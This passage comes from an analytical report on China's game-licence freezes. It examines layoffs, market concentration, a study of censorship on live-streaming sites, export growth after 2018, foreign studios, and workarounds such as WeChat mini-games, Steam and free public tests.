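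The freeze probably contributed to these cuts, since a company that cannot release new games needs fewer people to make them. But Perfect World said it was saving money because revenue had slumped. Revenue in late 2021 came mostly from games that already had licences, so the company probably had problems besides the freeze. Its later results support this. In 2024, when licences were plentiful and the Chinese market reached a record, Perfect World's games revenue fell by 28.5% and it lost 1.29 billion yuan, according to JETRO's 2026 edition. Bilibili's games revenue grew by 19% in the same year.

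There are no totals for jobs lost in either freeze. The reported layoffs were at companies big enough for journalists to follow, but most of the companies that closed were small, so the reports are a poor guide to job losses across the industry.

### Did Tencent and NetEase gain?

Tencent probably lost market share during the first freeze, at least for a time, although a freeze should help the largest companies by sparing old games and keeping out new rivals. Its games revenue fell by 4% in the third quarter of 2018, while the Chinese market grew by 5.3% over the year. Tencent also ran short of new games. Its head of games told Caixin Global that it had launched about 50 titles in 2017 but only 26 from January to October 2018, a drop of nearly 40% in the monthly rate.

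Smaller listed companies also had a bad year. In the first half of 2018, at least ten of them had revenue fall by more than 20%, and at least five had profits fall by half or more. But approvals stopped at the end of March, so half of that period came before the freeze. One founder told Caixin Global that the industry's reckless growth would have caused the same trouble without the freeze, and predicted that the survivors would become strong enough to challenge Tencent and NetEase.

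In *文娱需求强劲，把握景气子版块* (2020), Guoyuan Securities judged that the combined share of Tencent and NetEase had reached a high, stable level by late 2020. It thought large second-tier companies had gained as the smallest dropped out.

A chart by 李 and 路 partly supports this view. Around the end of 2019, Tencent and NetEase had 21 of the 30 highest-earning iPhone games in China. They had 17 in December 2020, and only 11 in one month that year. A count of games is a weak measure of revenue, because the top game earns far more than the thirtieth. Still, the two companies did not increase their share of the top 30 between the freezes.

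Tencent and NetEase's share of revenue is harder to measure because company totals include sales abroad. JETRO put Tencent's 2024 games revenue at 197.7 billion yuan and NetEase's at 83.6 billion. Together, these totals equal 86% of the Chinese market, which is much too high an estimate of their share. Yicai Global reported Tencent's revenue in China separately for the first half of 2026, when it made up 71% of the company's games revenue. Applying that proportion to 2024 gives about 141 billion yuan in China. The figures for the first half of 2025 are calculated from the growth rates in the Yicai article. NetEase's figures below include its sales abroad, so its true share is lower.

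| Period | Chinese market (billion yuan) | Tencent in China (billion yuan) | Tencent's share | NetEase, including abroad (billion yuan) | NetEase's share at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 325.8 | about 141 | about 43% | 83.6 | 26% |
| First half of 2025 | about 168 | about 83.5 | about 50% | about 46.8 | 28% |
| First half of 2026 | 188.5 | 92.7 | 49% | 50.7 | 27% |

Tencent now receives about half of what Chinese players spend on games. Its share seems to have risen between 2024 and 2025, though half-year and full-year figures may not be exactly comparable. Licences were easier to get in those years than at any time since 2019, so a shortage of licences cannot explain the rise. Tencent's older games should have raised its share during the second freeze, in 2021 and 2022, but the figures do not go back that far, so the evidence here neither confirms nor rules out a temporary gain.

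Licences did not go mainly to the largest companies. In 2020, 690 companies received an average of two each. The first list after the 2018 freeze included no Tencent or NetEase games.

### Takeovers and newer rivals

Takeovers can also concentrate an industry, because companies in trouble are cheap to buy. The clearest case is Century Huatong, which made car parts until it began buying game companies. Its *2021年年度报告* (2022) lists four purchases between 2014 and 2019. JETRO dates two of them, Diandian Interactive and the former Shanda Games, to 2018 and 2019, during or soon after the first freeze. But Century Huatong had started buying game companies four years before the freeze, so the freeze may have affected the timing or price of these deals without causing them.

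Century Huatong now ranks third by games revenue, according to JETRO, with 21 billion yuan in 2024, though Diandian earned about 70% of that, largely from a hit it first released abroad. Tencent owns 10% of Century Huatong, so Tencent's own sales understate its financial stake in the rest of the industry.

miHoYo, the maker of *Genshin Impact*, is the strongest evidence that the market was not closed to newcomers. In December 2020, between the freezes, it ranked second among Chinese publishers by mobile revenue outside China. FunPlus came first and Lilith third, and all three ranked ahead of Tencent and NetEase. JETRO reported that miHoYo's total sales fell 23% in 2024 to 4.7 billion dollars, or roughly 33 billion yuan. That is still more than Century Huatong's games revenue, although miHoYo does not appear in JETRO's ranking.

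But miHoYo was already seven years old when the 2018 freeze began. Its success shows that an established medium-sized studio could still become very large despite the freezes, partly by selling abroad. It doesn't show whether the freezes kept people from founding new studios in 2018 or 2021.

The recovery has been uneven, and Yicai Global's analyst said that games outside the top group had done poorly. But in the first half of 2026 the two largest companies grew more slowly than the market's 12%. Tencent's Chinese revenue grew by 11% and NetEase's total revenue by 8.3%. Century Huatong grew by 28%, and Giant Network doubled its revenue with a single hit. A Kingsoft executive said that a few small companies had gained most of the new players coming from games inside chat and video apps, and that this put medium-sized companies under the most pressure.

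Some large owners have left the industry. In March 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sold the game company Moonton to the Saudi group Savvy for over $6 billion. In August Alibaba sold its studio Lingxi to the investment firm Trustar Capital, reportedly for more than $1.5 billion. Neither studio went to Tencent or NetEase.

Advertising costs are another reason for concentration. 李 and 路 found that game companies ran nearly twice as many different advertisements in 2020 as in 2019, and that large companies and experienced advertisers made up more than half of the 20 biggest advertising buyers. A small studio with a licence still had to find players in that market, so some of the pressure on small companies would have existed without a freeze.

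### Do large firms obey more?

A government that controls content might welcome a market with a few large companies, because they are easier to supervise and have more to lose. *Impact of Market Structure on Regulatory Compliance* (Liu 2021) tested this idea on Chinese live-streaming sites and was later published as *How Allowing a Little Bit of Dissent Helps Control Social Media* (Liu 2025).

The study covers YY, the largest site of its kind at the time, and two smaller ones, 9158 and Sina Show. Each kept a list of words banned from chat. Researchers at the Citizen Lab in Toronto had decoded these lists and downloaded them every hour from February 2015 to August 2017. Liu picked 30 sensitive events that nobody could have predicted, such as the 2015 Tianjin explosions, and checked which sites banned related words within a week.

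YY did so for 16 of the 30 events, and each of the smaller sites did so for 7. YY also banned more words and usually acted sooner. The events were surprises, so the sites could not have prepared for them, and the sites' traffic showed no unusual trend beforehand. The comparison covers only three sites, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

Liu then built a model of why a small site might hold back. When a site censors, some of its users leave to look for one that does not. In simplified notation, a site censors if

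c₀ + c₁x + ε ≥ s·x + s·R / (N − 1)

The left side is the cost of defying the government, which rises with x, the site's share of users. ε is private information about how serious the request is. The right side is what the site gives up by obeying. It loses a share s of its own users and the chance to attract users who leave rivals that censor. R is the number of users on other sites, weighted by the probability that each of those sites censors, and N is the number of sites.

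When a site disappears, the remaining sites get larger, so they have more to lose by refusing to censor. But refusing also becomes more attractive, because unhappy users have fewer other sites to go to. A site that refuses gets half of the users who leave another site when there are three sites, and all of them when there are two.

Liu estimated the model from the 30 events and used it to predict what would happen if the government closed Sina Show or if the two smaller sites merged. The predicted share of users facing censorship in a typical event fell by 0.89% after the closure and 0.91% after the merger. If users could not move between sites, it rose by 4.41% after the closure and 1.20% after the merger.

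The predicted drops are small and probably exaggerated, because Liu assumed that people who leave a site are equally likely to try each of the others. YY had an estimated 6.4 million visitors a day, 9158 had 168,000 and Sina Show about 5,000. Few people leaving YY would have chosen Sina Show, so closing it should have made little difference to the others. Despite this objection, the finding that removing small companies does not automatically make a market more obedient still holds. Liu also calculated that a penalty equal to 0.71% of YY's expected profit, about 9 million dollars in 2016, would restore the earlier level of censorship after a merger. A government that prefers a few large companies could therefore keep them in line with small penalties.

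Games differ from chat because the state checks them before release. A streaming site can ignore a request for a week and win users, but a game without a licence mostly stays out of China's app stores, so it cannot attract players from its rivals there. Games are therefore closer to the version of the model in which users cannot switch, where fewer companies meant more compliance. The match is imperfect because players could still buy unlicensed games on Steam.

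Approval before release therefore gives a regulator more reason to be comfortable with large companies than Liu's main result suggests. This does not show that the NPPA wanted them to grow, and the Publicity Department official who complained about the "disorderly expansion" of capital was not calling for bigger companies.

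## Did developers move their business abroad?

Chinese developers sold many more games abroad after 2018, and tighter control at home was probably one reason. There is far less evidence that they moved staff or headquarters. "Offshoring" can mean any of these, but only moving existing developers or a head office takes part of the industry out of China. A studio in Guangzhou that sells its game in Japan still employs its developers in Guangzhou, and a company that opens or buys a studio in Seattle adds staff abroad but may keep everyone it has at home.

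### How much exports grew after the first freeze

The best causal evidence is about exports. In *Big push to export*, Li and Meng (2026) measured how many people outside China used Chinese games before and after the 2018 freeze. Their data, from the app-tracking company Data.ai, cover the 1,000 phone apps with the most active users in each of 20 countries from 2015 to 2019. They counted users instead of revenue because most apps are free to download and Data.ai has only rough estimates of what the apps earn.

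The first comparison is a difference-in-differences between Chinese games and other Chinese apps, such as music and book apps, in the same foreign countries. Relative to the other apps, Chinese games had about 97% more active users abroad in 2018 and 2019 than before.

A worldwide boom in mobile games could produce the same result without any change of policy in China. Li and Meng therefore brought in apps from other countries for a stricter comparison, which economists call a triple difference:

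effect = (growth of Chinese games ÷ growth of other Chinese apps) ÷ (growth of foreign games ÷ growth of other foreign apps)

Chinese games' growth, measured as users after 2017 divided by users before, was an estimated 97% higher than that of other apps and 62% higher than that of games from other countries. This implies that games from other countries also outgrew other apps, by roughly 22% (1.97 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 1.22). The margin of error around the 62% estimate runs from about 13% to 132%, so the study is much stronger evidence that exports rose than of how much they rose. Chinese games and the comparison groups followed similar trends from 2015 to 2017, but three years is a short period for checking this.

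| Measure of Chinese games abroad | Compared with other Chinese apps | Also compared with other countries' apps |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | +97% | +62% |
| Active users, without the top app in each group | +83% (uncertain) | +53% (uncertain) |
| Active users, without the top three apps in each group | +126% | +99% |
| Downloads | +36% | +5% (uncertain) |
| Devices with the game installed | +134% | +68% |
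| Total time spent playing | +267% | +213% |

"Uncertain" marks the estimates that fail the usual 5% test for being different from zero.

Downloads hardly rose on the stricter comparison, while the number of devices with a Chinese game installed rose by 68%. Li and Meng infer that foreign players were keeping Chinese games for longer, not trying more of them. They think developers moved money and staff time towards foreign players of existing games, through advertising, better translations and regular new events.

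### Which games and companies grew abroad

Most of the growth came from more Chinese games appearing in each country's top 1,000. The number of these games rose by 83% relative to other Chinese apps, while average users per game rose by only about 13%, an increase that could be due to chance.

The number of games that had appeared in a foreign ranking in an earlier year rose by 91%, against 66% for games new to foreign markets. Part of this difference arises because a game that was new in 2018 counts as an existing one in 2019. When Li and Meng left out 2019, the rise was 51% for existing games and 44% for new ones. They call both increases significant, but by their own figures the rise in new games is too uncertain to support that.

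The weaker performance of new games is surprising, because the freeze left studios with finished games they could not sell in China, and launching them abroad was the obvious way to earn something from them. Some studios surely did this, but the study counts a game only if it reaches a country's top 1,000, so it misses launches that attracted few players.

The companies that gained foreign users were already strong in China. Li and Meng separated companies with an app in the top 1,000 both in China and abroad before 2018 from companies that had reached the top 1,000 only abroad. Foreign users of the first group's games rose by about 42% relative to similar companies that made other apps. The second group's rose by under 3%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The study leaves out companies that had reached the top 1,000 only in China, because its method needs export figures from before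 and after the shock. Those companies had the most to gain from finding foreign customers, and the study cannot show how many tried.

Many small studios could not have afforded to launch games abroad. In Sixth Tone's *Stakes High as China’s Game Makers Gamble on Overseas Markets* (2023), a former director of overseas operations at NetEase estimated that a developer needed millions of yuan to gain a foothold in Southeast Asia and tens of millions to launch in North America. A consultant to smaller companies had often seen them go bust after spending hundreds of thousands of yuan on a failed launch. These accounts date from after the second freeze, when changes to Apple's privacy rules had made advertising to likely players more expensive. Costs may have been lower in 2018, but a studio running out of money while it waited for a licence was still poorly placed to expand overseas.

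### Why companies might go abroad before the home market shrinks

A freeze stops new games, but the companies in the study responded by doing more to serve foreign players of their existing games, even though their income at home had not fallen. Li and Meng explain this with a model in which companies act on what they expect.

In the model, each company runs one game in China and abroad over two periods and divides a fixed amount of effort between the two markets. Effort covers everything a company does after launch to attract and keep players. Attracting players in the first period makes the game better in the second, because people like games that many others play and because the company learns from how people play. Effort in China in the first period is therefore partly an investment in Chinese revenue in the second.

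In simplified notation, a company divides its effort in the first period like this:

effort at home ÷ effort abroad = (H₁ + δζH₂) ÷ (F₁ + δζF₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the company's home revenue in the first and second periods, and F₁ and F₂ are its foreign revenue. δ is the weight a company gives to future income, which Li and Meng set at 0.95. ζ measures how strongly today's players carry over to the next period, and they estimated it at about 0.6. Multiplied together, these make a yuan of second-period revenue count for about 0.57 of a yuan earned now.

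Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns 100 at home and 50 abroad in each period. The ratio is 2, so two thirds of its effort goes to the Chinese market. Now suppose it learns that its home revenue will fall to 10 in the second period. The ratio drops to 105.7 ÷ 78.5, or about 1.35, and the home share of effort falls to 57% before anything has happened to the Chinese market. Less effort at home then means fewer Chinese players and lower revenue there, which gives the company a reason to move still more effort abroad.

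In the second period there is no later period to invest for, and the company compares only what the two markets are worth at that point:

effort at home ÷ effort abroad = (value of home market ÷ value of foreign market)⁵

A market is worth more if it has more potential players, more revenue per player, weaker competition and a larger existing audience for the game. The exponent of 5 makes companies very sensitive to small changes in a market's value. If the home market loses 10% of its value and nothing else changes, the ratio falls by 41%. Li and Meng derived the exponent from a figure in earlier research on how retailers win customers, not from data on games, so the size of the response depends heavily on that figure.

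Li and Meng then chose the remaining unknown values so that the model reproduced four facts, including the 62% rise in foreign users. Matching those facts therefore does not test the theory. A better test is whether the model reproduces a fact they did not use, that companies with larger Chinese sales before 2018 shifted more strongly towards foreign markets. It does, although it overstates the strength of the relationship (0.85 against 0.62 in the data). Simpler models, in which companies react only to current sales, would not produce this pattern.

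With these values, strong companies cut their effort at home by 41% in the first period and triple their effort abroad. Because total effort is fixed, the share they spend at home falls from about 83% to about half. Weaker companies' share of effort at home falls from about 84% to 65%, and they benefit there because their stronger rivals pay less attention to Chinese players. The strong companies' share of the Chinese market falls by 5 percentage points. Tencent's weak third quarter of 2018 would fit this pattern, but Tencent also had fewer new games to release.

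Chinese players lose from this. Li and Meng measured how attractive all the available games were to players over the two periods, compared with what would have happened without the new restrictions. This measure falls by 32.7% if companies learn about the restrictions only when they take effect. It falls by 40.8% if companies expect the restrictions and shift effort early, and part of that loss comes before the market has shrunk. Companies gain little from shifting early. The strong ones lose 32.9% of their revenue instead of 35.1%.

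Those percentages leave out the most obvious harm of a freeze, the loss of games the regulator kept off the market. They also leave out studios that were never founded. The model includes no new games or studios, so all of the players' loss in it comes from companies neglecting games already on sale.

### Was it the freeze, or something else?

Li and Meng have to treat the freeze and the restrictions that officials announced in August 2018 as a single shock, because their data are annual. They count all of 2018 as "after", including three months when licences were still being issued. The 62% therefore measures the response to everything that made the Chinese market look worse, including the low number of licences in 2019. A short freeze with a known end date might have had a much smaller effect, because in the model missing licences matter only by changing what companies expect the market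 to become.

Another possible cause is that a few hit games happened to come out at the right time. In March 2018, the month approvals stopped, Tencent released PUBG Mobile outside China, a launch it must have planned before anyone knew about the freeze. PUBG Mobile is a "battle royale" game, in which up to 100 players fight until one is left. NetEase already had a similar game, Knives Out, in Japan. *需要内容取胜的游戏出海* (2019), a broker's report from the following spring, found that Chinese success in mature markets was still mainly in strategy and battle royale games.

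By a rough calculation, Tencent and NetEase accounted for a little over a quarter of the growth in Chinese mobile games' foreign revenue in 2018. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Tencent and NetEase see non-China mobile game revenue soar 500%*, their combined mobile revenue outside China reached $472 million that year. If a 500% increase means that it grew sixfold, they added about $390 million. The research company iResearch, whose figures appear on the Chinese government's website gov.cn, put the foreign revenue of all Chinese mobile games at 42.1 billion yuan, up 30.8%, or about $1.4 billion. The two sources may not define revenue in the same way.

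Li and Meng's own tests also suggest this. Without the top app in each group, the stricter estimate is 53%, close to the original, but the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be zero. Without the top three, it rises to 99%, perhaps because this also removes the biggest apps from the comparison groups. In the first comparison, Chinese games grew strongly at every level of popularity, from the top 200 to those ranked below 500. One hit is also unlikely to explain the 42% rise among strong companies, since that estimate averages over many companies. Hits probably produced part of the growth, but other games grew too.

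PUBG Mobile may still make the study's results look more precise than they are. The method largely treats a game's success in each of 20 countries as separate evidence, but a global hit arrives in most of them at once. PUBG Mobile's long matches could also help explain why playing time rose so much more than downloads, and Li and Meng did not repeat the playing-time test without the top apps.

The 62% also looks too high against revenue figures. iResearch put foreign revenue at about 32.2 billion yuan in 2017. If the restrictions had raised 2018 foreign revenue by 62%, revenue without them would have been only 26 billion yuan, a fall of a fifth in one year. That is unlikely, because exports had been growing. An effect near the bottom of Li and Meng's range, 13%, would imply underlying growth of about 16%, which is easier to believe. The new foreign players may have spent less than the existing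 ones, so a large rise in users could have produced only a modest rise in revenue.

The model also needs an extreme assumption to reach 62%, which is that companies expected the restrictions to cut the Chinese market's potential by about 91%. Revenue in China grew in both 2018 and 2019, and Niko Partners' *Chinese Game Company Earnings Rise, Despite Regulatory Issues* found that players' demand had not fallen during the freeze. Li and Meng reply that the 91% is relative to earlier hopes, and give the example of a company that had expected the market to grow by 90% and now expected no growth. But that would leave the market only 47% smaller than the company had hoped. For a 91% drop, companies would have to have expected the market to grow to about eleven times its size. It is more likely that something besides the restrictions helped to push up exports.

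State support is one possible reason developers moved abroad. *Global Competitiveness of China's Game Industry* (Jin, Takahashi and Furukawa, 2025) describes how officials restricted games at home while encouraging companies to sell them abroad. In 2023, for example, a district of Chengdu offered companies up to 200,000 yuan for testing games for foreign markets and up to 5 million yuan after release, depending on sales. One of the eight industry insiders interviewed for the paper said some companies used their export plans to build good relations with officials, hoping this would help their business in China. The same person also said companies went abroad because they could not see a long-term future at home, which is the explanation Li and Meng's model relies on.

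Nikkei Asia's *Game over?* reports that in July 2021, the month of the last licences before the second freeze, a Publicity Department official told a trade fair in Shanghai that the industry needed to become more international. The remark makes it doubtful that the export boom was as unintended as Li and Meng's subtitle suggests.

Tighter control in 2018 probably led companies that were already strong to quickly put more work into foreign markets. The rise in revenue was probably well below 62%, and nobody has measured how much of it the freeze itself caused.

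### Overseas revenue since 2018

The study stops in 2019, so only industry totals cover the second freeze. The table shows the industry association's figures for what games developed by Chinese companies earned outside China. The 2020 figure comes from 经济参考报 (2020), and the 2019 figure is calculated from the growth rate given there. The 2021 figure comes from 环球网's *国产游戏影响力不断增大* (2021) and the 2025 figure from 杨. The 2026 total covers January to September, adding the half-year figure in 陈's *上半年中国游戏市场收入1884.5亿元，同比增长12.17%* (2026) to the third-quarter figure in IT之家's *游戏工委：2026 年第三季度中国游戏市场实际销售收入 925.22 亿元* (2026). The figures for other years come from the association's annual reports.

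| Year | Revenue abroad (billion dollars) | Growth | Licensing in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.59 | +15.8% | No new licences from April until 29 December |
| 2019 | 11.59 | +21.0% | Reduced numbers |
| 2020 | 15.45 | +33.3% | Reduced numbers |
| 2021 | 18.01 | +16.6% | No new licences from August |
| 2022 | 17.35 | −3.7% | Licences resume in April |
| 2023 | 16.37 | −5.6% | Recovering |
| 2024 | 18.56 | +13.4% | Above 1,400 a year |
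| 2025 | 20.46 | +10.2% | Above 1,600 a year |
| January to September 2026 | 18.14 | about +25% | On course for over 2,000 |

Growth sped up after the first freeze, but it was fastest in 2020, when the pandemic kept people around the world at home. Jin and colleagues attribute the growth to both the regulations and the pandemic. National totals cannot show how much each contributed.

The second freeze had no clear effect on exports. Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese games earned $4.9 billion abroad in the third quarter of 2021, up 13% from the second quarter, when revenue had grown about 2%. Approvals stopped in late July, so the timing is consistent with companies immediately moving their advertising abroad. But overseas revenue then fell for two years. If the freeze did push companies towards foreign markets, the effect was too weak to outweigh the end of the pandemic boom and the rising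 cost of finding players. Many of the companies best able to export had also started doing so after 2018, so fewer were left to respond to the second freeze.

Exports fell less than domestic revenue in 2022, when the Chinese market shrank by 10%, so foreign sales gave exporters some protection in the worst year at home. This benefit comes from having customers in several countries and is little evidence of why companies sought them.

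Exports can grow quickly even when licences are not being restricted at home. Revenue abroad rose by 30% in the first half of 2026, while the NPPA was issuing licences faster than at any time since the first freeze. 关 (2026), in *上半年中国游戏收入放缓*, reported that mobile games' foreign revenue was growing at its fastest rate in about five years and that more licences had improved the supply of games. According to 陈, the growth came from long-running titles and successful new ones. Strategy games made up 47% of the foreign revenue of the 100 highest-earning Chinese mobile games, and the United States, Japan and South Korea supplied more than half of foreign mobile revenue.

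Granting more licences may even help exports, because a company can recover part of a game's cost in China before taking it abroad, or release it in both places at once. A freeze prevents both for new games. So it can encourage exports of old games while making it harder to fund the next ones, and the two effects would be difficult to separate in total export figures.

### Foreign studios and acquisitions

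Chinese companies also bought and founded studios abroad during and after the second freeze. In the autumn of 2021 TiMi, the Tencent subsidiary behind Honor of Kings, announced studios in Seattle and Los Angeles, its first in the United States. In 2022 Tencent made 12 investments and acquisitions in games, ten of them foreign, according to a broker's count reported by Sixth Tone. In one of these deals, Tencent and Sony together bought 30% of FromSoftware, the Japanese maker of Elden Ring. NetEase invested in at least ten foreign businesses that year and opened four studios, bringing its total abroad to six, with three in Japan, two in the United States and one in Canada.

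Chinese companies seem to have expanded abroad mainly to make expensive games for PCs and consoles, although the timing suggests some link with the freeze. They were strong in mobile games and believed they needed developers in America, Europe and Japan who had made such games before. Niko Partners' *Chinese video game companies are adapting their US strategies* (2025) dates NetEase's expansion to 2019–2023, so it began more than a year before the second freeze. A foreign studio would not have helped them avoid the licence either, since imported games need one too.

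NetEase began cutting back abroad in 2024, when licences were plentiful again. It closed or stopped funding several studios, including Ouka in Japan, Worlds Untold in Canada and Jar of Sparks in the United States. Two other studios it backed, SkyBox Labs in Canada and Liquid Swords in Sweden, cut staff. Judging only by the licensing record, NetEase might seem to have gone abroad because of the freeze and come home when it ended.

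Niko Partners gives other reasons, including that the foreign studios were expensive and slow and that the global market had weakened after the pandemic. In August 2024 Game Science, a Chinese studio with fewer than 150 employees, released Black Myth: Wukong, which cost about $70 million and became that year's best-selling game sold for an up-front price. It showed that a team in China could make the kind of game NetEase had been hiring abroad to make, for less money. Tension between the United States and China also made American studios riskier. These reasons would have applied whatever the NPPA did, which weakens the case that the freeze caused the expansion.

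Tencent has continued to expand in Europe and Asia, though it now examines deals more strictly. In October 2026, Supercell, a Finnish company in the Tencent group, bought all of the game developer Metacore (张, 2026, *世纪华通2026年第三季度营收111.81亿元，季度营收实现14连升*).

A Chinese company's foreign revenue is a poor measure of its exports if it has bought foreign studios, because their sales do not show that a Chinese studio found customers abroad. Tencent's international games revenue fell by 9% to 18.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元*. The main reason was that the same quarter of 2025 had been unusually good for Supercell, a Finnish studio that Tencent owns, and had included a new game from Techland, a Polish studio it also owns. Games developed by Chinese companies earned 15.6% more abroad in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

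The share of Tencent's games revenue that comes from abroad has hardly changed since the second freeze. It was 27% in the third quarter of 2022, according to JETRO, and 28% in the same quarter of 2026. Foreign games revenue grew by more than 60% over those four years, but games revenue in China grew almost as fast.

### Did staff or headquarters leave?

The only direct report of relocation comes from the former NetEase director, who told Sixth Tone that some divisions of Tencent's TiMi and LightSpeed studio groups had already moved to Singapore. The director had worked for a competitor and did not say how many people had gone or why. No source gives the number of developers who left China in either period, so relocation could have been larger than this remark suggests.

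IGG, the maker of Lords Mobile, is the clearest example of a company that moved its head office, but it moved nine years before the first freeze. It started in Fuzhou in 2006 and made Singapore its headquarters in 2009, according to JETRO. China already required approval for some online games by then. Tencent, NetEase and miHoYo still have their headquarters in China, unlike some Chinese AI companies that have moved abroad.

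A company can depend on foreign customers without moving abroad. 37 Interactive, based in Guangzhou, earned 2.17 billion of its 4.09 billion yuan of revenue (53%) abroad in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company announcement carried by 财经网, *三七互娱发布2026年三季报，境外业务稳步增长* (2026). Its foreign revenue had grown by 59% in a year. Jin and colleagues estimate that miHoYo, based in Shanghai, earns about 60% of its revenue abroad. Nintendo and Sony earn 70–80% of theirs outside Japan.

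China licenses games according to where they are sold, which helps to explain why so few companies moved. A developer in Shanghai can charge players in Tokyo without a Chinese licence, and most other countries have no such system. If the developer moves to Singapore, it still needs a licence and a Chinese publisher to charge players in Shanghai. Moving staff abroad therefore avoids no more approval requirements than exporting does. A company might still move to be near its customers, to recruit foreign staff or to make investors less nervous about Chinese politics.

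Foreign governments have also made selling abroad riskier. In January 2025 an American law aimed at TikTok led app stores in the United States to remove Marvel Snap, according to Niko Partners. An American studio had developed the game, but its publisher belonged to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The studio looked for an American publisher to replace it. Early in 2025 the US Department of Defense also listed Tencent as a Chinese military company, which Tencent disputes. A company that sells games abroad to escape one regulator can therefore lose access to players because of another, and moving its developers abroad would not help if its owner stayed Chinese.

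## What did developers make instead?

When licences were scarce, Chinese developers made games that needed no licence, sold games through Steam, kept older games going or ran new games under licences issued for other games. They clearly released far fewer newly licensed games. It is much less clear whether they became less inventive, because researchers have measured only some of the things "innovation" can mean.

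Licence counts measure new titles, and industry totals show that sales abroad rose after 2018. New genres, research spending and quality are harder to compare. Published genre figures cover only recent years. The NPPA's quality scores can't show whether quality changed after the first freeze, because scoring began in 2021 and the regulator lists only the games that passed.

### Games that earn money from advertising

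Developers could in practice release games without a licence if the games earned money only from advertising. Many of these are now mini-games, which run inside a larger app, such as Tencent's messaging app WeChat, so players don't need to download them from an app store.

Weixin's *Product Positioning and Feature Description*, an old guide for developers that still names the media regulator abolished in 2018, required companies to submit a licence for their mini-games. Individual developers needed only a software copyright certificate and a report on their own review of the game, but they could not charge players.

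Whether a mini-game needs a licence now depends mainly on how it earns money. According to *The Complete Guide to WeChat Mini Games* (Sabio, 2026), from a company that helps foreign developers publish in China, a mini-game that sells items to players generally needs a licence, while one funded by advertising needs a case-by-case assessment. For advertising-funded games, WeChat's *IAA 游戏发布指引* sets out a check of the developer's documents, a review of the game and an official registration. The registration takes much less time than a freeze. WeChat's registration instructions give about 10 to 30 working days for these games and 5 to 12 for games that charge players.

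The table shows the industry association's figures for mini-game revenue. The yearly totals come from 吴's *小游戏销售收入突破五百亿元* (2025), the 2024 split from 刘, the 2025 split from Youxi Chaguan's *In 2025, China's gaming market is projected to reach 350.7 billion yuan*, and the 2026 figures from 陈.

| Period | Mini-game revenue (billion yuan) | Growth | From purchases | From advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
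| 2023 | 20.0 | +300% | – | – |
| 2024 | 39.8 | +99% | 27.4 | 12.5 |
| 2025 | 53.5 | +34% | 36.5 | 17.1 |
| First half of 2026 | 31.7 | +36% | 21.1 | 10.5 |

About two thirds of mini-game revenue comes from purchases, for which a game generally needs a licence, so most of it does not come from bypassing the licensing system.

The boom also came too late to replace what the freezes removed. Mini-game revenue grew 300% in 2023, which implies that it was only about 5 billion yuan in 2022, when the whole market shrank by 30.6 billion. 刘 attributes the growth in 2022 and 2023 to changes the platforms made, and does not mention licences. WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, let users go from content in one app to a game in the other. WeChat also introduced a tool for converting games built with the Unity engine and let games store more data on the phone. Some developers may still have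 chosen mini-games because they could not get a licence, but no source counts them.

Mini-games made up 15% of the Chinese games market in 2025, according to 吴, though the association seems to count only purchases as sales revenue, which would make the share about 10%. WeChat had over 400,000 registered mini-game developers that year, and 80% of them were teams of fewer than 30 people, according to Youxi Chaguan's *300 Products Generate Over 10 Million in Quarterly Revenue*. Some of these developers may be inactive, but the format clearly attracts small teams.

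Large companies also release mini-games on WeChat. In May 2025, the publisher G-bits released one that reused material from one of its older titles, and it has been among WeChat's ten best-selling mini-games since that July. The company's chairman told investors that the platform offered a huge audience at a low cost per player.

Mini-games should be a good place to try new ideas because they are cheap and quick to make, but the trade site's *IAA* criticises developers for repeatedly making the same games about turning screws, moving cars and sorting coloured water. Advertising data partly support this. Insightrackr, a firm that tracks game advertising, found that the number of mini-games advertised in China rose from 34,300 in 2024 to 44,800 in 2025, while the share that were puzzle games rose from 36.5% to 46.6%. This shows that the supply has become narrower, but it doesn't measure how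 much developers copy, because a puzzle game can be original.

Lightly licensed games could be the most imitative even if licensing does not discourage copying. Advertising rewards games that people understand at once, and a small team can copy such a game in weeks. Both would encourage imitation under any licensing rule.

### Selling to Chinese players through Steam

Steam let Chinese studios sell to players at home without waiting for the NPPA. *Independent Game Production in Southern China* (Davies, 2024) describes this during the first freeze. Davies made six trips to Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Shanghai and Hangzhou between March 2018 and September 2019 and talked to independent developers, students, teachers and journalists. Among the developers, Steam was the most common way around the freeze. Davies quotes the head of the studio Pathea Games as saying that "100 percent of China's indie scene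 is alive because of Steam".

That was an exaggeration, since some developers gave their games away and others had salaried jobs elsewhere. Steam was also a small substitute for the Chinese market. It had about 30 million Chinese users, or roughly 5% of the country's 620 million players, and it sold PC games, while most of the industry's revenue came from mobile games. A studio with a finished mobile game could not simply move it there.

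Access to Steam's international store was never secure either. When an official Chinese version of Steam opened in February 2021 with only 53 games, players worried that the government would block the international version. At the end of 2021, during the second freeze, many players could not reach the international store for about a month, which Newzoo called an unofficial ban. The store was still available in October 2022, although most Chinese players used a paid service to speed up their connection.

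### Keeping old games alive

Companies could also keep updating the games they had already licensed. Mobile revenue grew 7.9% in the first half of 2026, and a broker's analysis, *万联证券：26H1游戏市场收入与用户规模持续增长* (金融界, 2026), attributes this mainly to steady results from older games such as Honor of Kings and Game for Peace. Several of the new games it names belong to established series and attracted existing fans at launch. Others, including the open-world game 异环, were not part of an established series.

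The freezes probably encouraged developers to keep updating old games instead of making new ones. The licensing rules have a similar effect in ordinary times, since a sequel or a large expansion needs a new licence and a modest update does not. But old games also earn much of the revenue elsewhere, and most countries don't license games. AppMagic, a company that estimates app revenue, found that games launched between 2015 and 2020 earned nearly half of the revenue of the world's top mobile games. The age of China's leading games is therefore weak evidence that the freezes had this effect.

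Large companies could also run new games without a licence, as long as they did not charge. *Research on the Loopholes in the Supervision System* (Chen and Jiang, 2020) describes how Tencent offered its mobile version of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds as a free public test before it had a licence. The test continued through the 2018 freeze, and Tencent later replaced the game with a licensed one, Game for Peace. Tencent lost revenue during the test but kept its players.

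The rules did not clearly allow such tests, but Tencent could run them because it had its own ways of reaching players. Small studios could not build an audience this way during the freeze because they depended on app stores, which had to check for a licence before carrying a game.

### Running a game under another game's licence

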